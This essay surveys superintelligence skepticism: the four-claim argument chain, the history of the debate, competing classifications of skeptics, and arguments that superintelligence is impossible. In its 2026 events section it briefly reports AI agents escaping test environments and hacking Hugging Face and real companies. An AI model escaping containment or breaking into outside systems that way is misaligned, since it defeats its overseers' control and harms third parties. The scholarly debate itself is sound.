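# Superintelligence skepticism: its varieties, and the charge that it serves political ends

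## What do superintelligence skeptics doubt?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual respects. Nobody has built it, but some AI researchers, philosophers and company executives believe that someone may within years or decades, and that human extinction could follow. Superintelligence skeptics doubt at least one step of the argument behind that belief. They agree on little else. Some think superintelligence is impossible, some think it is possible but centuries away, and some expect it soon and look forward to it.

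### The terms

Until recently most AI systems were narrow, meaning each did one task or a few related tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect in September 2026, counts narrow systems as the real successes of AI in recent years.

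Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across many domains at about human level, and people often treat it as the precursor of superintelligence. The standard is loose. Ball complains that the industry counts only abilities it can measure and sell, such as mathematics, and leaves out empathy, so its "AGI" does not describe human intelligence at all. He may well be right about the word, but the worry about superintelligence doesn't depend on it, since a machine with great engineering skill and no empathy would still be a cause for concern.

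Superintelligence is an even looser term. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that it has no precise definition, and that two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. But a superintelligent machine has to outperform people at nearly all tasks, so one that beats everyone at chess and at predicting protein structures, and can do nothing else, is still narrow.

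The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. *The Singularity*, a 2010 philosophical analysis by David Chalmers, takes Good's reasoning as the basic argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

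An explosion is one route to superintelligence, and a slow climb is another, so a person can doubt the first and still expect the second. (Writers on AI now usually call the mechanism recursive self-improvement.)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

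### Four claims in a chain

The case for concern comes in many versions, but most of them need four claims:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They may build it soon enough for the matter to deserve attention now.
3. It would be dangerous by default, that is, unless its makers took special and successful care.
4. Its makers would find it hard to control.

The third claim does not require a malicious machine. Singal notes that the people most worried about AI have long insisted on this. They often give the example of a "paperclip maximizer", a system that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips so competently that it uses up everything else, including people.

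Each kind of skeptic rejects a different claim in the chain. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the first, or something close to it. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by Scott Alexander, quotes an open letter in which Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that increases from animals to people to superintelligence. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. The second claim fails if the machine is far enough off. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) reads Chalmers's own timetable as putting human-level AI centuries away and greater intelligence some decades after that, so that no one now living would see either. Some people answer the third claim by saying that a superintelligent machine's intelligence would make it benevolent, and some answer the fourth by saying that we could always turn it off. Both replies appear in the long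 catalogue of objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), which is one of several published attempts to classify the skeptics.

A skeptic needs to reject only one claim in the argument for worrying about superintelligence. Someone who thinks it would be easy to control, for example, can accept that it is possible, near and dangerous if mishandled, and still see no great cause for alarm. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, made this argument more generally. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of if-then steps, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse."

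This reasoning is valid, but it rebuts only one of the arguments. Yampolskiy points out that somebody might design a dangerous AI on purpose. In that case, it would not matter whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

Doubting a claim is also different from rejecting it, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each is the probability of a claim given that the claims above it are true, and the last row is their product.

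| Claim | Worried reader | Skeptic about danger | Undecided on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Soon enough to matter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dangerous by default | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Hard to control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.135 | 0.0054 | 0.0625 |

The worried reader ends up at about one in seven and the skeptic at about one in 185, although they differ on only one row. The third reader, who gives every claim a 50% chance, still arrives at one in sixteen. That is an enormous risk of human extinction; few people would board an airliner with those odds of crashing. So a skeptic who wants to dismiss the conclusion needs to be very confident that at least one claim is false, or to argue further that risks of this size don't deserve much attention.

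The multiplication rule requires each probability to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. People tend to forget this and judge each claim separately, as if the four were independent, which they aren't. Suppose the world could be one of two equally likely ways. In one, intelligence scales up easily and easily escapes its makers' control, and each of the four claims has a probability of 0.9. In the other, it does neither easily, and each claim has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over the two, each claim has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.0625. The correct probability that all four claims are true is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 0.33, which is about five times as high.

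The dependence can also run the other way. If superintelligence looked dangerous and uncontrollable, people might refuse to build it, so strong evidence for the last two claims would lower the probability of the second. Prinz includes a lack of motivation among the things that could prevent superintelligence from ever arriving. The chain is best used to find where two people disagree, and the overall probability obtained by multiplying its steps is much less trustworthy.

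### A short history of the dispute

The argument is nearly as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer answering typed questions could pass for a person. He then worked through nine objections. One started from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Machines therefore have limits, and the objector assumes that the human mind has none. Turing answered that nobody had proved this assumption. Others said that a machine would never be kind, fall in love, or do something really new. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were small and each built for one job.

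Turing named another objection "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that there can't be any. He wrote that this objection called for consolation more than refutation. All nine objections concern whether a machine can think, which is roughly the first claim in the chain, and danger comes up only as a reason for not wanting to believe that one can. *What if computers could think?*, a later discussion of his test, quotes his admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments, which was why he had taken such pains over the contrary views. By 1951 he was writing about danger directly. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him as expecting machines to outstrip human powers before long and to take control at some stage.

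Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do so well at his test that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No computer had done this by 2000. Ball recounts that some of the researchers who founded the field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth expected human-like thinking even sooner, within a couple of decades.

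For a long time, missed forecasts of this kind were skeptics' best evidence. In 1965, the year Good described an intelligence explosion, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that early success on easy problems had not carried over to hard ones because people do not think by following explicit rules. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its promises, partly because the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem. British funding shrank. Researchers call such a period of lost money and interest an AI winter. A second one began at the end of the 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists.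 People who worked through the winters had a professional reason to distrust large claims about AI, whether hopeful or frightening.

That mood was still strong in 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel of leading researchers on AI's long-term future, partly in response to public talk of a coming "singularity". In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. They wanted someone to explain to the public how unlikely these things were. But they also saw value in research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some panelists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

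Disappointment with the field's progress explains much of this skepticism. In their report, the chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called that progress somewhat disappointing. Skepticism that rests on slow progress can weaken when progress speeds up. About five years later one of the chairs, Bart Selman (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*), told an audience that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he said, because machine perception had finally begun to work.

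*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, became a standard text for the worry. It set out why a machine might pursue goals that its makers never intended, and why they might fail to stop it. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Selman recalled the 2009 panelists feeling that the warnings came from outside the field, but skeptics could no longer say this after the 2023 statement.

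The dispute reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew more than 150 million views within days. Unusually, people still at the company backed it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan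 to align superintelligence.

The public was already uneasy. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

Skeptics responded within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saw the warnings as a way of telling investors how important the product is. On the right, as Tom Ough (2026) describes in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, a researcher named Parker Thayer saw a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion", and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op". Coxon had denied in advance that this was a marketing stunt,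 and he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the race would do later.

Marcus, who defended Coxon against the personal attacks, said that Coxon could testify about what people at the two companies think but was speculating, like everyone else, about what AI will do by 2030. Sincere fear among insiders is evidence against the theory that the fear is an act. It is also some evidence about the four claims, since insiders see models before the public does, but it can't replace an argument for or against any of them.

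### Doubting superintelligence and criticizing today's AI

Marcus, Ball and Seymour all think that AI is already doing harm, and all dismiss talk of imminent extinction. A person can hold either opinion without the other, but the two appear together so often that they are easily confused.

The 2009 panel is the clearest case of doubting superintelligence without criticizing AI. Its members doubted the intelligence explosion but shared, in the chairs' words, "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI's influence on medicine, education, commerce and science. Coxon comes close to the reverse. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he fears later systems that can improve themselves and act more independently, and was not accusing today's chatbots of anything like mass murder. In October he told the New York City Council that AI could bring society great benefits, according to *Cựu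 nhân viên OpenAI cảnh báo các hãng AI không kiểm soát*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Some people hold both worries. Yampolskiy, for example, thinks that present software is already hazardous to privacy and useful to criminals, and that superintelligence would be far worse.

Some critics link the two subjects with an argument about attention. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as writing that if we build regulations around "a future fantasy" we give up on governing the technology in front of us. He may be right, but in calling it a "fantasy" he assumes that some step in the argument for superintelligence fails, and the rest of his claim is about how politicians divide their time. Someone could accept all of his complaints about the present and still think superintelligence likely.

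A chatbot that bungles a simple question gives some reason to think that superintelligence is further off, but not that it would be safe. A product that its makers cannot control may even support the fourth claim. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, used present failures in this way. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he pointed to models that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

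## How have scholars classified the skeptics?

Scholars have sorted superintelligence skeptics by what they doubt, how they react to the subject, who they are, and what mistake they seem to make. The same remark can count as a forecast in one scheme and a fallacy in another. It matters who does the sorting, because most of these scholars believe the skeptics are wrong.

### The main schemes

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, grouped skeptics by the claim they doubt. Some hold that nobody can build superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation that it would need a more advanced class of computing than humans or existing AI can produce. Others hold that superintelligence is not imminent enough to merit attention. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought it unlikely within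 25 years. The last group thinks superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic. It includes the philosopher John Searle, who held that an unconscious machine could not decide for itself to attack anyone. Baum meant the groups as illustrations and did not try to cover every skeptic. He also took no side on who was right, because his subject was how people might use such doubt for political ends.

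Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, classifies skeptics by how they react to hearing about the danger. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* about explaining the danger to a technical audience, whose replies all begin with "But". Some listeners deny that the problem is real. Others deflect by accepting that it is real but saying that we shouldn't try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it. Others offer an instant solution, such as keeping the machine in a box or merging with it. Russell allows that some of the denials have substance and that some of the instant solutions come close to the true nature of the problem, "perhaps by accident".

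Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue builds on the lists of Baum, Russell and Turing. He sorts 35 named objections into six families, mostly by subject. The technical family is the largest, with thirteen objections, ranging from the claim that superintelligence is impossible to the claim that an AI without a body can't hurt us. He lists the objectors separately. Some are non-experts, and he complains that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to comment. Some are "wrong experts", who know how to build AI but have not studied how to make it safe. He also lists professional skeptics such as Shermer, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the argument, and people whose money, career or psychology inclines them to think that AI is safe.

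Two years later Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, published a much longer survey. They sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under nine headings plus a miscellaneous group. They coined one of the headings, "negative anthropocentricism", for the belief that some ability or quality is unique to humans, so no machine could have it.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Main contents |
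|---|---|---|
| Baum, 2018 | The claim doubted | Cannot be built; not imminent enough to merit attention; probably not catastrophic |
| Russell, 2019 | The reaction | Denial; deflection; instant solution |
| Yampolskiy, 2021 (objections) | Subject, mostly | Priorities; technical; AI safety; ethical; biased; miscellaneous |
| Yampolskiy, 2021 (people) | The objector's shortcoming | Non-experts; wrong experts; professional skeptics; ignorant of the literature; skeptics of a straw man; conflict of interest and bias |
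| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023 | The supposed error | Illusions about time; not worrying because something is uncertain; other priorities; illusions of impossibility; trust in human control; giving up or having faith; negative anthropocentricism; gatekeeping and authority; predicting from history; miscellaneous |

### One remark in every scheme

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". The remark is hard to classify because it combines several claims. It implies that superintelligence is a long way off, that nobody is trying to bring it about, and that people could presumably deal with it when the time came. In a reply that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, Russell identifies all three claims and calls the analogy false, because people are already putting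 huge resources into making AI more capable.

Baum puts Ng among those who doubt that superintelligence is imminent. According to Baum, Ng thinks it may be possible but is so unlike existing AI that worry is premature. This fits Ng's remark, if we set aside the suggestion that the problem would be easy to manage. In Russell's scheme, the remark is denial if Ng means that there is no real problem, and deflection if he means that the problem is real but can wait.

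Yampolskiy (2021) does not discuss the remark, but it could fit at least three entries in his catalogue. "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" are both in the priorities family. "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", in the AI safety family, fits if Ng meant that nobody can prepare for something so unfamiliar. Two labels from the list of people also apply to Ng, regardless of his remark about Mars. He counts as a wrong expert and, at least while he worked for Baidu, as someone with a conflict of interest.

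Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss the comparison under "Crux of Time Illusion". Under the same heading they cite Ng's view that the future is too uncertain for such worries to mean much, although their next heading, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", describes that view almost exactly. They cite Ng again in the miscellaneous section for doubting that AI is on the path to consciousness.

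Saying that Ng doubts the timing is more useful than saying only that he is a wrong expert under an illusion, because readers can then ask how far off he thinks superintelligence is and whether distance alone is a reason to ignore it.

### Where the categories mix things up

Baum's scheme has problems too. Under the heading "not imminent enough to merit attention", he groups Etzioni's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive with an argument about what deserves attention. That argument comes from Kate Crawford, a founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who says that superintelligence distracts people from the problems of existing AI, especially AI that worsens inequality. She could make the same argument even if superintelligence were due in five years.

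He also has no group for people who think superintelligence would be easy to control. He places Ben Goertzel, who leads projects to build AGI, with Searle among those who expect no catastrophe, though their reasons differ. Goertzel thinks that giving a machine good values would be somewhat but not extremely difficult, and that its builders would have good opportunities to check their work. If machines began to do harm that nobody had programmed into them, it would seriously weaken Searle's argument, but Goertzel could reply that the builders should have checked more carefully.

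Yampolskiy includes the view that control is easy but splits it across three parts of his classification, so readers who want to assess it have to gather the arguments themselves. The technical objections include the suggestions that we could turn a misbehaving AI off, reprogram it, or keep it as a tool. The priorities family includes the hope that AI will improve slowly enough to give us time to prepare. The miscellaneous family includes the beliefs that ordinary research will solve the problem automatically, or that regulation will.

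Some categories group opposite opinions together. Yampolskiy lists "AI Can't be Safe" among the objections about AI safety, but it is a reason not to spend money on safety research rather than a reason to feel calm. Three of the four papers he cites for it are his own. The heading "Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith" in the 2023 survey covers both fatalists, who think nobody could control a superintelligence, and optimists, who trust that it will be kind. They share a heading because both would leave the problem alone, but the fatalists may accept every step of the argument for danger. Russell's "deflection" has the same difficulty because it includes people who think the problem is real and cannot be solved.

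Schemes that sort people have a further problem because one person can hold several views. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, for example, place Pinker under at least five of their headings. This is untidy but harmless as long as the headings classify arguments. It would be a mistake to assume that Pinker must be only one kind of skeptic.

### Skeptics and deniers

Yampolskiy also distinguishes skeptics from deniers. He borrows terms from the climate change debate and defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. The definition is of little use unless such a consensus exists, which is a separate question.

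In 2021 he distinguished skepticism from denial by which machines a person had in mind. He called it "pure denialism" to deny that existing systems pose any risk. Doubting the danger of future superintelligence was only skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that does not exist. By this rule, someone who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale is a skeptic, and Crawford, who objects to the harm existing AI does, is not a denier.

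He does not apply this rule consistently. By his definition, the members of the 2009 AAAI panel are skeptics, because their doubts concerned future machines. Yet he proposes to "de-bias" the panel's advice on educating the public as a way of reducing "AI risk denialism". He also counts people who accept the science but fail to act on it as implicit deniers.

In 2023 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy defined skeptics differently. Denialists, in their terms, dismiss the idea that AI poses any danger, while skeptics accept some danger but doubt its extent and want more research. Their definition depends on how much danger a person sees, not on whether it comes from present or future machines. A person who sees no danger in superintelligence, and so was a skeptic under the earlier definition, may well be a denialist under theirs.

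The distinction between skeptics and deniers was supposed to protect reasonable doubters. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe skeptics as measured and discerning in their introduction, but their conclusions ask people to "explicitly call out instances of AI risk skepticism", which the 2021 paper had asked for only in cases of denialism. A label that shifts so easily is a poor tool for describing a dispute. "Denier" is also an accusation, which is justified only if the accuser has already won the argument.

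### Does sorting by error assume that the skeptic is wrong?

Scholars can sort arguments by their mistakes only after finding those mistakes. If Ng turned out to be right about the timing, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy would have to remove him from their survey, while Baum would not have to reclassify him.

This objection can go too far. Logic textbooks routinely sort arguments by error, and some arguments about AI do contain plain errors. Russell collected a few from AI researchers and called them instantly regrettable. One is that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. That argument fails because a calculator can do nothing else, which a person can see without holding any opinion about superintelligence. There is also good reason to group arguments that share a reply when the aim is to answer the skeptics, as it was in the 2023 survey.

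But then each entry needs a demonstrated error, and many lack one. In discussing the illusion of impossibility, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the claim that technological progress is slowing down "readily disproven", because change has been rapid and at times exponential. The speed of AI progress since then makes their view look like a decent forecast, but at the time they and the skeptics were only making different forecasts.

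Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, is a stranger case. A note under "Crux of Time Illusion" records his estimate of a 90 percent likelihood that things will go well by default, which leaves up to a 10 percent chance that they won't. In 2026 newspapers treated Hubinger as an alarmed insider for giving a figure of much the same order. The two estimates concern somewhat different things, but it is odd to list Shah among mistaken skeptics because of his.

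Yampolskiy says skeptics are very smart and ethical, but his six kinds of skeptic do not include a competent person who has read the best arguments, understood them and still disagrees. He thinks such people are rare, because he finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could study the best literature and remain unconvinced. He would discount non-experts for lacking training in the field and AI researchers for having the wrong training, which leaves AI safety researchers to judge AI safety. When skeptics object that many safety researchers don't write code, however, he lists the objection under bias.

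The 2023 survey does something similar within a single section. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy criticize skeptics for claiming that only a select few are qualified to judge AI risk. They then accuse AI researchers who make confident claims about safety of "epistemic trespassing", or making confident judgments outside one's own field, and recommend that AI safety experts assess those judgments. They may be right that building a machine and foreseeing its dangers are different skills, but a field judged only by its own members will rarely be found wrong.

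The same survey is inconsistent about motives. In the introduction, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that it will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later they write that they cannot "in good faith comment" on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, and suggest that readers look into motives on both sides of the debate for themselves.

An argument that superintelligence is centuries away is just as good when a technology executive makes it as when someone with no stake in the industry does. Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something, such as a company's report that its own tests found no danger. It is therefore reasonable to ask about motives, but as a separate question. Baum treats it as one, since his three groups don't depend on his distinction between intellectual and politicized skepticism. The question applies to both sides of the debate.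 Yampolskiy ends his paper by declaring that, as a safety researcher, he would gain if the field of AI safety flourished.

### Sorting arguments and premises

Two papers from 2025 examine the skeptics' arguments rather than their failings. In one of them, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments that are common in the media, which they call Distraction, Human Frailty and Checkpoints for Intervention. They set out each argument as premises and conclusions without attributing it to any particular person, aiming for a fair version whether or not any one critic endorses all of it.

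The Distraction Argument is essentially Crawford's complaint, and here at last it gets a place that has nothing to do with dates. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
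- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it prompted both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could fund work on present problems as well as future ones. Someone could dispute each of these points without taking a view on whether superintelligence is possible.

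*Why They Disagree* (2025) goes into finer detail, breaking individual people's reasoning into premises and labeling each one as factual, definitional or evaluative, and as explicit or implicit. For example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen concludes that the arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation. His explicit premises include an evaluative one, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and a factual one, that the arguments contradict themselves by describing an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. Six of the nine premises behind his conclusion are implicit, so the analysts had to supply them.

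The method can show where a disagreement lies. Andreessen concludes that the people warning about superintelligence have not met the standard of proof, not that it is impossible, distant or safe. Someone who agrees with him about every fact might still want precautions on much weaker evidence.

But assigning the labels also takes judgment. *Why They Disagree* labels as factual the implicit premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. What seems extraordinary depends on what a person already expects, so it is doubtful that the premise is purely factual. Analyzing a whole position this way is also slow, and the result describes one person's case rather than a family of cases.

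### Why sort by the claim doubted?

A neutral scheme should use labels that the skeptic would accept and that would still be accurate if the skeptic were right. "Thinks superintelligence is centuries away" is such a label, but "Crux of Time Illusion" presumes that the skeptic is wrong. The scheme should also classify views rather than people, since one person can hold several, and separate beliefs about what will happen from judgments about what matters.

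Sorting skeptics by which of the four claims in the chain they dispute follows Baum's principle but adds a separate category for control. It also groups arguments that need the same kind of evidence. Bringsjord's case depends on the theory of computation, Etzioni's on forecasting, and Goertzel's on what engineers can check before they switch a machine on.

| Claim doubted | Skeptics whom Baum discusses | Objections that Yampolskiy lists |
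|---|---|---|
| People can build it | Bringsjord, McDermott | "Superintelligence is Impossible" |
| Soon enough to matter | Etzioni, Ng | "Too Far"; "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" |
| Dangerous by default | Searle | "Superintelligence is Benevolence"; "AI Can't be Conscious" |
| Hard to control | Goertzel | "We can Always just Turn it Off"; "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" |
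| None of these | Crawford, if her point is only about priorities | "Let the Smarter Beings Win"; "AI Can't be Safe"; "Keep it Quiet" |

Some of the placements depend on definitions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks that machines might exceed human intelligence but not massively, so he counts as doubting the first claim only because superintelligence is defined as AI *much* more capable than humans. The meaning of "dangerous" matters too. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the risk that an AI pursues goals of its own from the risk that people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by creating a new pathogen. Misuse does not require superintelligence, so doubting the four claims is no reason to dismiss that risk.

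The last row holds objections that don't fit this scheme. People who say "Let the Smarter Beings Win" may accept that superintelligence would replace humanity, and welcome it. Those who want to keep the subject quiet are worried about research funding and regulation. Neither group has to doubt any of the four claims, so they are not skeptics in this sense, even though they oppose the same policies. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof doesn't fit in a single row either, because it can apply to every claim in the chain. If he merely withholds belief, he is like the reader who was undecided about all four claims but still had plenty to worry about.

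## Is superintelligence impossible?

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean that no machine can match human intelligence, that machines can match it but never vastly exceed it, or only that present methods will not produce superintelligence. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Even if today's chatbots can't be developed into superintelligence, some other kind of machine might achieve it. And machines that matched human intelligence without vastly exceeding it could still do most human jobs.

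### Can a machine match a human mind?

Selmer Bringsjord starts from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer, with unlimited time and memory, that can compute anything an ordinary computer can. It cannot solve some well-defined problems, such as working out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians can describe "super-Turing" machines that would solve this problem, but nobody knows how to build one.

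In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers finds two arguments in Bringsjord's work. One is about reaching human level:

1. Human minds are super-Turing.
2. AI can never be more than Turing-level.
3. So AI can never match human minds.

The other is about going far beyond human level, and it would apply even if humans were only Turing-level themselves:

1. A Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing machine.
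2. Vastly superhuman intelligence would have to be super-Turing.
3. So ordinary AI can never lead to vastly superhuman intelligence, however many generations of machines design their successors.

Chalmers sees little reason to think that human minds are super-Turing, meaning that they can do what no Turing machine can. Bringsjord has defended the idea with arguments from Gödel's theorem, which one of Turing's imagined objectors also relied on, but Chalmers thinks these arguments fail. If human minds are super-Turing, some natural process must give brains this ability, since humans are presumably natural systems. Engineers might then use the same process in an artificial system.

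Bringsjord's argument against machines surpassing human level treats intelligence as a class of computation. Chalmers points out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be Turing-level yet differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of the range. Chalmers also doubts that a Turing-level machine could never create a super-Turing one. Computability theory rules this out only for a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an AI that could manipulate physical objects might build a machine that used them.

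Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine could run every company and laboratory on Earth without being able to solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

### Is learning to be human-like too hard?

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it, such as time and data, grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases.

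They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. She needs to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way. The bar is very low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviors and *B*ₛ the set of human-like behaviors in situation *s*, her program *A* has to satisfy

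Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. If 3 of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, it is 3 percent. The extra term, ε(*n*), can be small, but it must not shrink too quickly as the size of a situation's description, *n*, grows. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success isn't negligible.

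The proof that she will fail uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of inputs with their outputs, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable. The rest is a proof by contradiction:

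1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were data about human behavior.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, and repeat the process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect one exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so the fast learning method can't exist.

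Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the flaw is in what the proof assumes about the data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's data as coming from human behavior, but their proof allows data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned well from human behavior might learn nothing from the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the second step would fail.

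The proof does not depend on the data being about humans. Guerzhoy observes that one could replace human-like intelligence with recognizing pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, and "prove" that machines cannot learn that either, although they learned to do it years ago. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

Human behavior is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and what people see has the regularities of natural images. A learning method with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit such structure, which is how a type of neural network designed for images succeeded on ImageNet. Defenders of the proof might reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so some of their behavior must be as hard to learn as the worst artificial data. Guerzhoy answers that nobody has shown this,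 and that the task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is tractable.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a theorem that bears on his point. An agent's average score depends on how much weight each task gets, and changing the weights can bring the average as low as the agent's score on its worst task, but no lower. An agent that scores 99 percent on nine tasks and 5 percent on a tenth averages about 90 percent if all ten count equally, and 5 percent if only the tenth counts. So anyone who claims that a machine is generally intelligent has to say which tasks they mean and how much each one counts.

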